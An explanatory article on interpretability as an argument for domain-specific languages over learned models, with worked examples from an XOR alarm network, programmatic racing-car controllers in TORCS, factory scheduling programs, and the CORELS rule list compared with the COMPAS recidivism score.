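# Interpretability as an argument for domain-specific languages over opaque learned models

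## The argument and the terms it uses

A domain-specific language (DSL) is a programming or rule language with a limited vocabulary made for one kind of problem. A team can write a machine's behaviour as a short program in a DSL, or it can train a model on data, which encodes the behaviour in a large set of learned numbers. Many researchers argue for the program wherever it works, because people can read and check it. Critics reply that this advantage disappears once the program grows large or its symbols no longer correspond to the things they name. The dispute appears in work on vehicle controllers, criminal-justice risk scores, welfare rules, access permissions and general AI.

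### Programs and parameters

Van Deursen, Klint and Visser, in *Domain-Specific Languages*, a survey from 2000, define a DSL by its "expressive power focused on, and usually restricted to, a particular problem domain". An everyday case is SQL, the language in which people query databases:

`SELECT name FROM members WHERE joined < 2020`

The line returns the names of all members who joined before 2020, and a club secretary who has never programmed could guess that. In a general-purpose language such as Python, in which a programmer can write any computable procedure, the same request may take instructions to open a file, go through the rows, compare each date and collect the results. *When and How to Develop Domain-Specific Languages* (Mernik, Heering and Sloane, 2005) lists SQL and Excel among widely used DSLs and describes domain-specificity as a matter of degree. Cobol, the old business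 language, falls between C++ and a pure notation for grammar, much closer to C++.

Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of a linear model that predicts a salary from age and years of schooling. One parameter multiplies age and another multiplies schooling, so each corresponds to a named quantity. A deep neural network has millions or billions of parameters, and each one affects the output through many others. Rudner and Toner consider "black box" the wrong term for such a network, since anyone who has the model can look up every number in it. But that person still lacks a way to connect the numbers to concepts, such as why the model mistook a cat for a dog. In this sense, a model is opaque if someone can inspect its full contents without learning why it behaves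 as it does.

Ordinary software, even when it is complicated, is easier to explain than a language model. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a delivery app that lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that in. He says nobody can give a comparably precise reason why a language model chooses one word over another.

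### One rule in two forms

Suppose a building has two sensors, a and b, and the alarm should sound if exactly one of them is on. In a DSL for alarms the whole program might be:

`alarm when exactly one of (a, b) is on`

The language allows a sensor two values, on and off. Logicians call this function "exclusive or", or XOR. A small neural network can compute it too:

`f(a, b) = relu(a + b) - 2*relu(a + b - 1)`

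The function relu (rectified linear unit) returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. On counts as 1 and off as 0, and an output of 1 sounds the alarm. The network has two units, one for each relu. Its parameters are the weights on the inputs (all 1), the offsets inside the units (0 and -1) and the weights on the units' outputs (1 and -2). The input weights and offsets are the same as in a textbook solution by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, which Cinar and Gaussier (2017) reproduce in their lecture slides.

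| a | b | relu(a + b) | relu(a + b - 1) | f(a, b) | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | silent |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | alarm |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | alarm |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 - 2 = 0 | silent |

The two forms give the same output for every input that the rule permits. Someone who has to vouch for the alarm may need to predict an output, find a fault, check a property, and change the system safely. These are the audit tasks, and their difficulty depends on which form the person is working with.

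A reader can predict the rule's output at a glance but needs a few sums to predict the network's. If the alarm wrongly went off when both sensors were on, the error in the rule would be the phrase "at least one" instead of "exactly one". In the network, it could be a -1 in place of the -2, which a reader would find only after working out what the -2 was for.

A property might be that the alarm stays silent when every sensor is off, or that it makes no difference which sensor is which. With four possible inputs a checker can simply try them all, in either form. Thirty sensors have more than a billion combinations, and there the checker wants formal verification, which means proving by computer that a system has a stated property for every permitted input. Mernik and colleagues count this among the reasons to build a DSL, because the equivalent patterns in general-purpose code are often too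 complex or too loosely defined to analyse. (For general-purpose languages, no single procedure can settle such questions about every program.)

The rule and the network differ most in how easily they can be changed. To add a third sensor to the rule, an engineer writes (a, b, c). The obvious edit to the network is to replace each a + b with a + b + c. This works unless all three sensors are on, in which case the output is 3 - 4 = -1. The correct network needs a third unit, + relu(a + b + c - 2), which nothing in the original formula suggests.

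The rule and the network also differ on inputs outside the table. A worn sensor might send 0.5. The rule's types exclude that value, so the DSL's checker can reject it before the rule runs, but the network accepts it. With a at 0.5 and b at 0, the output is 0.5, which is neither alarm nor silence. With both at 0.5, the output is relu(1) - 2*relu(0) = 1, a full alarm, because the network depends only on the sum of its inputs and two half signals add up to a full one. Even with these types, somebody still has to decide at what voltage "on" begins, and that decision is in wiring or code that a reader of the rule never sees.

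Nor are these weights the only ones that work. Since relu(10z) equals 10*relu(z), an engineer can scale up what goes into a unit and scale down what comes out:

`0.1*relu(10a + 10b) - 8*relu(0.25a + 0.25b - 0.25)`

The rescaled network computes the same function for every input, though almost every number in it is different. Reordering the units within a layer also leaves the function unchanged. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives both symmetries in general form, and *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts d! orderings and d independent scaling factors for a layer of d units. A layer of a hundred units has about 10^158 orderings, before any scaling.

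A different network, relu(a - b) + relu(b - a), also reproduces the table exactly, so testing the four permitted inputs cannot distinguish it from the original. But with both sensors at 0.5, it returns 0, while the original returns 1.

### Four premises

The interpretability argument for DSLs rests on four premises:

1. The representation, that is, the form in which someone writes a behaviour down, decides which questions about it are cheap to answer.
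2. The vocabulary of a DSL matches concepts that its readers already have.
3. A short text fits in a reader's head.
4. The text that people read is the text that the machine runs.

If all of these claims are true, a checker can carry out the audit tasks with less effort on a DSL program than on an opaque model that performs equally well. Any one of the claims can be false even if the others are true.

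The claim about questions that take little effort to answer has a classic source in the psychology of problem solving. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, call two representations informationally equivalent if a reader can infer the same things from both. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, any inference that is quick and easy from one is also quick and easy from the other. A table of coordinates and a graph of the same points are informationally but not computationally equivalent, because a reader sees the peak of the curve at once on the graph but has to search for it in the table.

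Larkin and Simon's first and simpler example is a mechanics problem with three pulleys, some ropes and two weights. The task is to find the ratio of the weights when nothing moves. They wrote the problem down twice, as a list of formal sentences and as the same facts indexed by their place in a diagram, and applied the same rules of physics to both. Either way, the solver gets the answer, five to one, in seven steps. With the sentences, it has to look through 138 elements, because the facts for each step are scattered down the list and some steps require checking that no other rope holds the weight. With the diagram, the next fact is almost always beside the last one, so almost no search is needed. The 138 comes from a model solver with a fixed way of searching, not from timing people, so it is better evidence of where the extra searching comes from than of how much a human reader would have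 to do.

The alarm mostly fits this account. If the sensors can only be on or off, the rule and the network are informationally equivalent, but the audit tasks show that they are not computationally equivalent. However, the network strictly contains more information, because a reader can recover the rule from it, while the rule doesn't determine an output for a sensor value of 0.5.

Larkin and Simon also insist that how easy a form is to use depends on the reader as well as the form. Physics students who have never learned to draw inferences from diagrams get little out of them. The argument therefore depends heavily on its premise about vocabulary. Van Deursen and colleagues maintain that domain experts can understand, validate and modify DSL programs themselves, and often write them, because a DSL uses the idiom of its domain. They present this as a known benefit and report no test on readers.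 Five years later, Mernik and colleagues still called the quantitative validation of DSLs' benefits hard, and "an important open problem". The drawbacks are easier to identify, since somebody has to design and maintain the language and its users have to learn it. Whether they then read it well is a question of comprehensibility, which means how well people can use a model after reading it, as measured by testing them.

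Readers can also misinterpret a model whose terms they know. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives the example of a linear model of flu risk with a weight for vaccination. That weight may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity, so a reader who understands the word "vaccination" can still draw the wrong conclusion from its weight.

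For the premise about short texts, Lipton supplies the vocabulary that most later writers use. A model has simulatability if a person can take an input and the parameters and step through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. It has decomposability if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation of its own. Algorithmic transparency concerns training: whether people understand the learning algorithm well enough to prove, for example, that it will settle on a unique solution. (Some later writers have moved this last term. In *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) it refers to the route from input to output.)

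The two-unit alarm network passes on simulatability, as the table shows, and on decomposability, since the first unit counts the sensors that are on, the second counts those beyond one, and the output is the first count minus twice the second. But if an engineer had trained the network instead of choosing its weights, there would have been no guarantee in advance that training would produce these weights.

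There is no agreed way to measure simulatability. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a survey that gave people a formula and multiple-choice questions about its output. This tests only prediction, and results can differ for the other audit tasks. Lipton observes that a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, may be enormous even though the path for any single case is short. A clerk could follow one applicant's path in a minute but could not feasibly check the whole tree to make sure that no applicant gets an absurd result.

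The last premise, that people read what the machine runs, sets DSL programs apart from explanations added to an opaque model afterwards. Lipton describes a game-playing agent paired with a second model meant to put the agent's strategy into words. Researchers trained the second model to reproduce human players' explanations, so its sentences can be plausible without describing how the agent decides. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a classification, have a related weakness, since changing one pixel may make the map look very different. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has built on such worries to make a general case for using readable models in high-stakes decisions.

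A DSL program avoids the gap between model and explanation, though not completely. Van Deursen and colleagues note that many DSL programs are translated into calls to a library, and that DSLs are designed partly to hide the library's details. Someone who reads "exactly one of" in such a program is trusting that the programmer implemented those words correctly. According to Mernik and colleagues, some DSLs are not meant to run at all. If a programmer has to rewrite a text from one of these DSLs in another language before a machine can use it, the people checking the original are not reading the code that runs.

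### Size and form

The alarm network's two units are about as easy to follow as the rule, so being a network is not enough to make a model unreadable. Lipton argues that rule-based systems, decision trees and linear models are not intrinsically interpretable, and that an unwieldy list of rules could be less transparent than a compact network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* agrees that nobody could work out a decision by thought alone from a very large number of simple rules. Comparing a ten-line program with a billion-parameter network therefore changes both the kind of model and its size, and the program may be easier to follow because it is shorter.

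Form does seem to matter at small sizes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on XOR, the alarm rule, and then tried to recover the rule by exhaustive search. They found 85 different sub-networks that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each had about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates, on average. As they increased the layer size from two units to five, the median number of such interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

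XOR can be written in many ways too. Méloux and colleagues count 56 equivalent formulas even with only AND, OR and negation and at most three levels of nesting. But a programmer who writes the rule down picks one formula, which the reader can see, whereas several interpretations fit the trained network. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that this may not matter to someone who only wants an explanation that predicts the output or helps to control it, and they warn that their networks are toys. For the alarm, all the interpretations would predict the four outputs equally well. An engineer who had to repair or extend the network would be worse off, since two interpretations that place the same logic gate in different units imply different places to edit.

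## A racing-car controller written as a short program

The alarm rule had only four inputs, but driving a car requires continual decisions based on changing sensor readings. Researchers usually train a neural network for problems like that. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) instead got a simulated car to complete laps with a program of a few lines.

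A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. In reinforcement learning, a computer improves a policy by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. A programmatic policy is a program rather than a neural network. The car drives in TORCS (The Open Racing Car Simulator), where its policy receives readings from 29 sensors and sets the steering and acceleration. The reward depends on the car's speed, its angle to the track and its distance from the centre line.

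### The language and the sketch

The DSL contains numerical constants, basic operators such as addition and comparison, and two functions for using past readings. If `h` is the history of one sensor, `peek(h, -1)` returns its latest reading and `peek(h, -2)` the one before that. `fold` combines the items in a list one by one, so `fold(+, h)` adds up the readings in `h`. In TORCS, `fold` covers only the five latest readings. A type system catches common mistakes, such as requesting a reading beyond the end of the history.

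Even this small language allows far too many programs for a computer to search. The designer therefore supplies a sketch, a grammar that fixes the outline of the program and leaves gaps for the search to fill. In slightly simplified notation, the sketch for TORCS is:

```
P ::= peek(target - h, -1)
I ::= fold(+, target - h)
D ::= peek(h, -2) - peek(h, -1)
C ::= c1*P + c2*I + c3*D
B ::= c0 + c1*peek(h1, -1) + ... + cm*peek(hm, -1) > 0 | B or B | B and B
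E ::= C | if B then E else E
```

Each line lists what the symbol on the left can stand for, with a vertical bar between alternatives. P, I and D are the parts of a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, a standard tool in control engineering that moves a reading towards a target based on the current error, the sum of recent errors and how fast the reading is changing. A program E is either one PID controller or several, with conditions B that determine which one to use.

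Much of what makes the resulting program readable is in place before any learning happens. Verma and colleagues assume that a car can drive well by switching between PID controllers, so the search only has to find the conditions, the sensors and the numbers.

### How the search works

A computer could look directly for the program with the highest reward, but a small edit to a program can change its reward over a whole lap erratically. Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), the algorithm that Verma and colleagues propose, has an easier goal, which is to imitate a network that already drives. It goes as follows:

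1. Train a neural driver by reinforcement learning. Let it drive a lap, and record the sensor readings together with the network's actions.
2. Generate a pool of programs that come close to those actions, let each one drive, and keep the one with the highest reward.
3. Let the current program drive a lap. For every situation it meets, compute what the network would have done, and add the pair to the imitation data.
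4. List program outlines similar to the current one, shorter ones first. Tune the numbers in each, and choose the program whose actions are closest to the network's over all the data.
5. Let the new program drive. If its reward is higher than before, go back to step 3. Otherwise stop and return the previous program.

The distance in step 4 is the sum of ‖e(h) − N(h)‖ over all recorded histories h, where e(h) is the program's action and N(h) is the network's. The algorithm does the tuning with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the trials so far and uses that model to choose the next one. The whole procedure is a kind of distillation, which means training or searching for a simpler model that imitates a more complex one.

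Step 3 deals with a weakness of plain imitation. A half-finished program may steer towards a wall, which a competent network never does, so recordings of the network's driving don't show how to recover. When Verma and colleagues left this step out, twelve hours of searching produced no program that could finish the race on either of their two training tracks. Leaving out the sketch had the same result. Without the network to imitate, the search found a program for the easier track that took more than twice as long per lap as the full method's, and none for the harder one.

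### One learned program, line by line

This is the acceleration program that NDPS found on Aalborg, the harder training track. RPM is the engine speed and TrackPos is the car's position across the track, with 0 on the centre line.

```
if 0.001 - peek(TrackPos, -1) > 0 and 0.001 + peek(TrackPos, -1) > 0
then 3.97 * peek(0.44 - RPM, -1)
     + 0.01 * fold(+, 0.44 - RPM)
     + 48.79 * (peek(RPM, -2) - peek(RPM, -1))
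else 3.97 * peek(0.40 - RPM, -1)
     + 0.01 * fold(+, 0.40 - RPM)
     + 48.79 * (peek(RPM, -2) - peek(RPM, -1))
```

The two comparisons in the first line are both true when TrackPos is between -0.001 and 0.001, which means the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track. The target engine speed is then 0.44, and otherwise it is 0.40. The rest is the same in both branches. The line with 3.97 pushes the engine speed towards the target in proportion to the current gap. The line with 0.01 adds a little for gaps that have lasted over the past five readings. The line with 48.79 resists any change between the last two readings.

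Suppose the car is in the middle and the engine speed has been steady at 0.40. The gap is 0.04, so the output is 3.97 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 0.20 + 0, or about 0.16, a gentle push on the accelerator. If the engine speed has just risen to 0.40 from a steady 0.39, the last line contributes -0.49 and the output is about -0.33. The program backs off because the engine is speeding up too fast, even though the car is still below its target speed, and few readers would guess this without doing the sum.

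A reader can also see that the condition should rarely matter. If -1 and 1 are the edges of a track ten metres wide, the faster target applies only in a strip one centimetre wide. In the program for the easier track, CG-Speedway-1, the threshold is 0.0001 and the strip is one millimetre wide. Verma and colleagues also searched for programs without if-statements. The one found for CG-Speedway-1 was only 0.04 seconds per lap slower. The one for Aalborg was about six seconds slower, though its numerical constants may also have differed.

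The steering program has no condition at all:

```
0.97 * peek(0.0 - TrackPos, -1)
+ 0.05 * fold(+, 0.0 - TrackPos)
+ 49.98 * (peek(TrackPos, -2) - peek(TrackPos, -1))
```

The controller steers the car back to the centre line and resists sideways movement. Its two programs use only two of the 29 sensors, RPM and TrackPos, and neither sensor measures the road ahead. The car therefore can't prepare for a bend, and starts to turn only when it has begun to drift from the centre line.

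### Lap times and new tracks

The network was faster on the tracks it was trained on. The program took 13% longer per lap on CG-Speedway-1 and 45% longer on Aalborg. On four tracks not used to train either one, the program finished every race, while the network crashed in all of them.

| Track | Training track | Program | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | same | 1:01.56 | 0:54.27 |
| CG Track 2 | CG-Speedway-1 | 1:40.57 | crashed after 1,608 m |
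| E-Road | CG-Speedway-1 | 1:51.59 | crashed after 1,902 m |
| Aalborg | same | 2:38.87 | 1:49.66 |
| Alpine 2 | Aalborg | 3:16.68 | crashed after 1,688 m |
| Ruudskogen | Aalborg | 3:19.77 | crashed after 3,232 m |

The program also steered more smoothly. The standard deviation of its steering commands was about a quarter of the network's on both training tracks. To test how well the controllers handled faulty sensors, Verma and colleagues randomly blocked RPM and TrackPos, the two sensors the program depends on. With a blocking probability of 50%, the program drove 1,976 metres on CG-Speedway-1 before crashing, while the network drove 21 metres. At 90%, the program drove 200 metres and the network 17.

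The program has no such advantage in simpler environments. On three classic control games, including balancing a pole on a cart, the best programs all scored below the network. The pole-balancing program scored 183 points, below the 195 a policy needs to count as solving the game.

A year later, *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) reported a larger comparison, with 25 training runs on each of five tracks. The network crashed on its own training track in 24% to 92% of runs, depending on the track. The NDPS programs had the same crash rate on every track, so imitating a network that drives badly seems to produce a program that drives badly too.

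The new algorithm, PROPEL, has no fixed teacher. It starts with a slow, simple, hand-written controller, trains a network to add corrections to the controller's output, and then searches for a program that imitates the corrected controller, repeating the process several times. The resulting programs crashed in 4% to 16% of runs but were still far from reliable on new tracks. Out of 20 pairings of a training track with a different test track, most of the programs finished in 10 pairings, and most of the networks finished in 2.

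### A slower network also copes with new tracks

A policy generalises out of distribution when it works in conditions unlike those it was trained in. Verma and colleagues' results seemed to show that programs do this better than networks. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected that the programs did better simply because they drove more slowly and so could handle sharper turns.

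They tested this by changing one number in the network's reward:

`reward = β*V*cos(θ) - |V*sin(θ)| - V*|d|`

V is the car's speed, θ its angle to the track and d its distance from the centre line. The first term rewards speed along the track, and the other two penalise sideways movement and driving off-centre. In the original experiments β was 1. Lowering β to 0.5 halves the reward for speed along the track but leaves the penalties unchanged, so the network learns to drive more cautiously.

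Ten of the 13 cautious networks that could complete CG-Speedway-1 also finished on CG Track 2, and nine finished on E-Road. All four cautious networks that could complete Aalborg finished on both Alpine 2 and Ruudskogen. They averaged 2:46 per lap on Ruudskogen, more than half a minute faster than the program. On CG-Speedway-1 they averaged 1:17, slower than the program.

These figures leave out the networks that never learned to complete a lap of their training track (17 of the 30 trained on CG-Speedway-1 and 11 of the 15 trained on Aalborg). The experiment shows that a network can generalise as well as the program, but that this kind of training often produces no usable driver. NDPS has the same problem because it needs a trained network to imitate.

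Rajabpour and colleagues found a similar effect in Karel, a set of tasks in which a robot moves around a grid. Earlier researchers had trained networks on small grids, and those networks mostly failed on grids of 100 by 100 cells. Rajabpour and colleagues used a simpler network, limited its input to the cells around the robot, as the programs' DSL does, and added the robot's last action. This network got perfect scores on the large grids in four of five tasks, compared with two for the earlier programs. In the third environment, in which a car has to leave a tight parking space, neither the programs nor the networks did well. Two of 30 programs solved all 100 test cases and none of 15 networks did, but the networks solved slightly more cases on average (18% against 16%).

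Rajabpour and colleagues still see uses for programs, because people can choose a language that makes policies easier to understand and verify, reuse parts of one program in another, and build in knowledge that reduces the amount of training. They also expect programs to generalise better when a task needs a data structure that networks struggle to learn, such as a stack or a queue. Their example is a maze with wide corridors, where following a wall no longer works. A network with memory rarely reached the goal, even in mazes of the size it was trained on, 20 by 20 cells. A search in which a language model rewrites Python code produced breadth-first search, which uses a queue, and this program solved mazes of any size.

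This last comparison is weaker than it looks because the Python program could read the position of every wall and of the goal, while the task as Rajabpour and colleagues describe it lets the agent sense only neighbouring cells. They criticise the earlier work for unequal inputs too. Python is also a general-purpose language, so the result supports programs with loops and queues more than it supports small DSLs like the one for TORCS, which can't express a queue.

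The 2026 version of the paper, *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, replaces the comparison between programs and networks with two conditions. A representation allows generalisation if it contains a policy that generalises and if the search can find that policy. The paper argues that the DSLs in the earlier studies describe roughly the same policies as networks. The acceleration program fits this view because it consists of two linear formulas and a switch, which a small network could approximate closely.

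Learned drivers have also improved since 2018. Grooten (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, reports that in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, a single learned policy reliably drove 100 vehicles it had never trained on. New vehicles are a different test from new tracks, and fair comparisons between programs and learned policies are still scarce. *EliteTable* (2026), which describes a search over the source code of policies, lists matched comparisons with neural training as future work.

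### The four audit tasks

If programs have no general advantage on new tracks, the case for the TORCS controller depends on how well people can check it. Verma and colleagues call interpretability qualitative and hard to demonstrate by experiment. They present the program's text as evidence and report no tests with readers.

Anyone with a calculator can predict the controller's next output in about a minute, but not whether the car will finish a lap, which depends on thousands of outputs and on how the car responds to each.

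Some faults are visible in the text. For example, the steering program does not use information about the road ahead, and one condition almost never applies. The numbers are harder to judge. The search selected 48.79 because it made the program drive like the network, and a reader cannot tell from the program whether 30 would have been safer.

The program's greatest strength is that people can check its properties. Verma and colleagues used a computer to prove that if the last six engine-speed readings change by less than 0.006 in total, the acceleration output changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. A reader can confirm this by hand. The line with 48.79 can change by at most 48.79 × 0.006, or 0.293, and the line with 3.97 by 0.024. Switching between the two targets adds 0.161, and everything else is negligible, so the total is 0.478. About a third of that comes from the if-statement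 that switches targets, so a team that wanted a smoother ride could start by changing it.

The same arithmetic reveals a mistake in the paper that nobody could have caught by looking at the network's weights. The paper gives a similar guarantee for steering, with a limit of 0.11 if TrackPos changes by less than 0.006. But a single step from 0 to 0.005 changes the output of the steering program above by about 0.25, and the steering program for CG-Speedway-1 also breaks the limit. The 0.11 is probably a misprint, because the printed numbers exactly reproduce the paper's overall steering limit of 101.08.

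In 2018, Verma and colleagues judged a proof for the network out of reach. The network had three layers of 600 units, and a leading verification tool had been tested by its developers only on networks up to 300 units wide. A solver proved a smoothness property of a PROPEL program in 0.49 seconds. These guarantees all concern only the program's outputs. Proving that the car stays on the road would also require a mathematical model of the car and the track.

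The program is also easier to change. An engineer can slow the car by lowering the targets of 0.44 and 0.40. Rajabpour and colleagues had to change the reward and retrain to slow the car driven by the network, and most of the new networks could not finish a lap. Verma and colleagues do not report trying an edit like this to the program, so it is unclear how often a sensible-looking change would make the car crash.

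All of this also depends on the simulator supplying TrackPos as a ready-made number. On a real car, another system, probably a neural network, would have to work out the position from camera images, and reading the program would not help anyone check that system. Verma and colleagues tested only ready-made inputs and leave perception to future work.

### Scheduling jobs in a factory

Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, apply the approach to job-shop scheduling. A factory has a set of jobs, each of which must pass through several machines in a fixed order, and the aim is to finish the last job as early as possible. Many factories use simple dispatching rules, such as doing the shortest task first. Hu and colleagues' system, ProRL, writes a program that switches between five such rules as conditions change. One of its programs is:

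```
if 1.00 + 0.79*LD - 0.84*AM + 1.20*AO - 0.84*JD - 1.84*ST > 0
then MWR
else if -1.11 - 0.24*LD + 1.66*AM + 1.35*AO - 1.98*JD + 1.46*ST > 0
then LOR
else SPT
```

MWR picks the job with the most work remaining, LOR the job with the fewest operations remaining, and SPT the job with the shortest next operation. AM and AO are the shares of machines and operations that are available. LD, JD and ST measure the unevenness of machine loads, remaining job times and remaining operation times, respectively.

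Unlike NDPS, ProRL searches for a program without imitating a network. It makes random changes to the program's structure, tunes the numbers in each variant by Bayesian optimisation, and keeps the program that produces the best schedule. On all 16 groups of problems in two standard collections, its schedules were shorter on average than those of any single rule and of a neural network trained to choose among the same rules. In the group with the largest problems (100 jobs and 20 machines), they were 1.02% longer than the best known schedules, compared with 7.06% for the network. CP-SAT, a conventional solver given an hour per problem, did better on the other 15 groups, but it outputs only a schedule, not a rule that a person could reuse. ProRL trains a separate program for each problem, so these results do not show whether a program that works for one week's orders would work for the next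 week's.

They limit programs to a depth of four nested choices because people find large programs hard to understand. This limit can make the programs perform worse. Hu and colleagues prove that the shortfall of the best program from the ideal policy is at most proportional to c^d, where d is the depth and c is a constant below 1, if nearby situations have similar values and every condition divides the possible situations finely enough. Under those assumptions, deeper programs can come closer to the ideal.

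A reader can predict this program's choice with a few multiplications. If all five measures are 0.5, the first sum is 0.235 and the program picks MWR. If ST rises to 0.7, the sum falls to -0.133, the second condition is true, and the program picks LOR. The measures' names may mislead a reader, though. Hu and colleagues call LD "machine load balance", but its formula divides the difference between the highest and lowest loads by the highest, so a high value means that the loads are badly balanced. JD and ST have the same problem, so an operator who trusted the names would read three of the five terms backwards.

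In a section headed "Policy Verification", Hu and colleagues plot 20,000 sampled decisions and observe that the three rules form separate clusters. The plot suggests how the program behaves but proves nothing about unsampled cases. They also had ChatGPT-4.1 explain the program in plain English. They did not ask factory staff to read it, but they say that studies with human subjects would be valuable future work.

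## A three-rule list and a secret score for predicting reoffending

Judges in many US states use risk assessments to help decide the length of a convicted person's sentence (Humerick 2020, *Reprogramming Fairness*). Private companies own some of these tools, including COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. Its owner, Northpointe, now called Equivant, keeps the calculation secret. On data from one Florida county, a program of three if-then rules predicted new criminal charges about as accurately as COMPAS did.

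### A secret formula

The readable programs for racing and scheduling competed with neural networks, but COMPAS is not a neural network. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) distinguishes functions that are too complicated for anyone to understand from functions that their owners keep secret. Publishing COMPAS would probably make it readable, whereas a large network would stay just as hard to understand if its weights were published.

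Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, describe how the score works. Northpointe collects up to 137 items of information with a questionnaire and combines them into subscales, such as history of violence. It then adds up the subscales and two age variables, each with its own weight. With the weights numbered, the documentation's formula for the risk of violent crime is:

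```
risk = - w1*age - w2*(age at first arrest)
       + w3*(history of violence)
       + w4*(vocation and education)
       + w5*(history of noncompliance)
```

Northpointe converts the result to a score from 1 to 10 by comparing it with results for a local population. Experts designed the formula from criminological theory, without using a standard machine-learning algorithm. Outsiders know the formula's general form but not its weights.

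The secrecy has led to confusion even about the form of the formula. If the formula in Northpointe's guide is accurate, the lowest scores at each age should lie on a straight line, but Rudin and colleagues plotted the Florida scores and found a curve. Northpointe replied that the guide was an informal description for practitioners. The news organisation ProPublica had earlier reported in *Machine Bias* that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to be predicted to commit a future crime, even after accounting for age, sex and criminal history. Rudin and colleagues consider this result invalid because ProPublica's assumption about age seems wrong, but they can't confirm their own reconstruction.

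Northpointe also says that every agency using COMPAS can see the variables and the scoring process. Defendants can't see either, and in *Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case, the court required reports containing a COMPAS score to warn that the company had withheld how it weighs the factors.

### The rule list and its accuracy

ProPublica released the data behind its investigation, which covers people in Broward County, Florida, who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 and 2014. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used 6,907 of these records to predict who would face a new criminal charge within two years. Their algorithm, CORELS (Certifiably Optimal RulE ListS), found a program that can be written like this:

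```
man aged 18-20                  -> yes
aged 21-22 with 2 or 3 priors   -> yes
more than 3 priors              -> yes
anyone else                     -> no
```

"Priors" means the number of previous offences. A reader goes down the list and stops at the first rule that applies. For example, a man of 30 with five priors gets a "yes" from the rule about more than three priors. Rule lists are a very small DSL, with a vocabulary of a few facts about a person and two possible answers. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) notes that rule lists can express more than decision trees of the same size, so they can be more compact.

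Angelino and colleagues split the data into ten parts and, on each part, tested a list learned from the other nine. The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, counting a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. Accuracy varied by about two percentage points between the ten parts, so the gap is too small to matter. Eight other algorithms, including random forests, which combine many decision trees, were not significantly more or less accurate.

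None of these predictions is very accurate. Since 46% of the people had a new charge, predicting "no" for everyone would be right 54% of the time. The test is also a little unfair to COMPAS because it reduces a ten-point score to a yes or no. COMPAS is also partly meant to identify what help a person needs, which the rule list doesn't do.

### How CORELS finds the list

CORELS starts with a set of possible conditions. For the Florida data, these come from a person's sex, age band, number of priors and juvenile record, alone or in pairs. After removing conditions that apply to almost nobody or almost everybody, Angelino and colleagues had about 122. The algorithm looks for the list with the lowest value of this objective:

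`R = share of training cases misclassified + λ * number of rules`

The penalty for each rule is λ (lambda). With λ at 0.005, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by more than half a percentage point.

Take 100 invented people, 46 of whom face a new charge:

| Group | People | New charge |
|---|---|---|
| More than three priors | 30 | 20 |
| Men aged 18-20 with at most three priors | 9 | 5 |
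| Everyone else | 61 | 21 |

List A predicts "yes" for people with more than three priors and "no" for everyone else. It makes 10 + 5 + 21 = 36 mistakes across the top, middle and last groups, so R = 0.36 + 0.005 = 0.365. List B adds a second rule that predicts "yes" for men aged 18 to 20. It makes 10 + 4 + 21 = 35 mistakes, so R = 0.35 + 0.010 = 0.360. B is better because its R is lower.

If λ is 0.02, A scores 0.38 and B scores 0.39, so A wins. With the real data, a penalty of 0.02 likewise led CORELS to keep only the rule about more than three priors in all ten runs. The program's length therefore depends partly on a penalty that a person chose.

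There are about 25 billion possible lists of up to five rules. CORELS avoids trying them all by using branch and bound, a method that discards any partial candidate that cannot lead to a better result than the best one so far. It starts with an empty list and adds one rule at a time. For each partial list, it adds the errors that the existing rules make to the penalty for those rules. Adding more rules cannot bring R below this sum, because later rules cannot reclassify people whom an earlier rule has already classified.

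Suppose 80 of the 100 invented people are men, and 41 of the men face a new charge. A list that starts by predicting "yes" for all men already makes 39 mistakes, so its R must be at least 0.39 + 0.005 = 0.395. List B's R is only 0.360, so CORELS can discard every list that starts this way. With 122 conditions, that includes about 200 million lists of exactly five rules.

Other bounds remove more candidates:

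- Every rule in the best list must correctly classify at least a share λ of the training cases, or deleting it would improve the objective. In the Florida data, that means at least 32 people.
- Two partial lists with the same conditions in a different order cover the same people. CORELS keeps only the more accurate one.
- If two people have identical recorded features but different outcomes, every list is wrong about one of them. CORELS adds these unavoidable errors to the bound. When Angelino and colleagues left this step out, the search was still unfinished after running more than 180 times as long and using about 250 gigabytes of memory.

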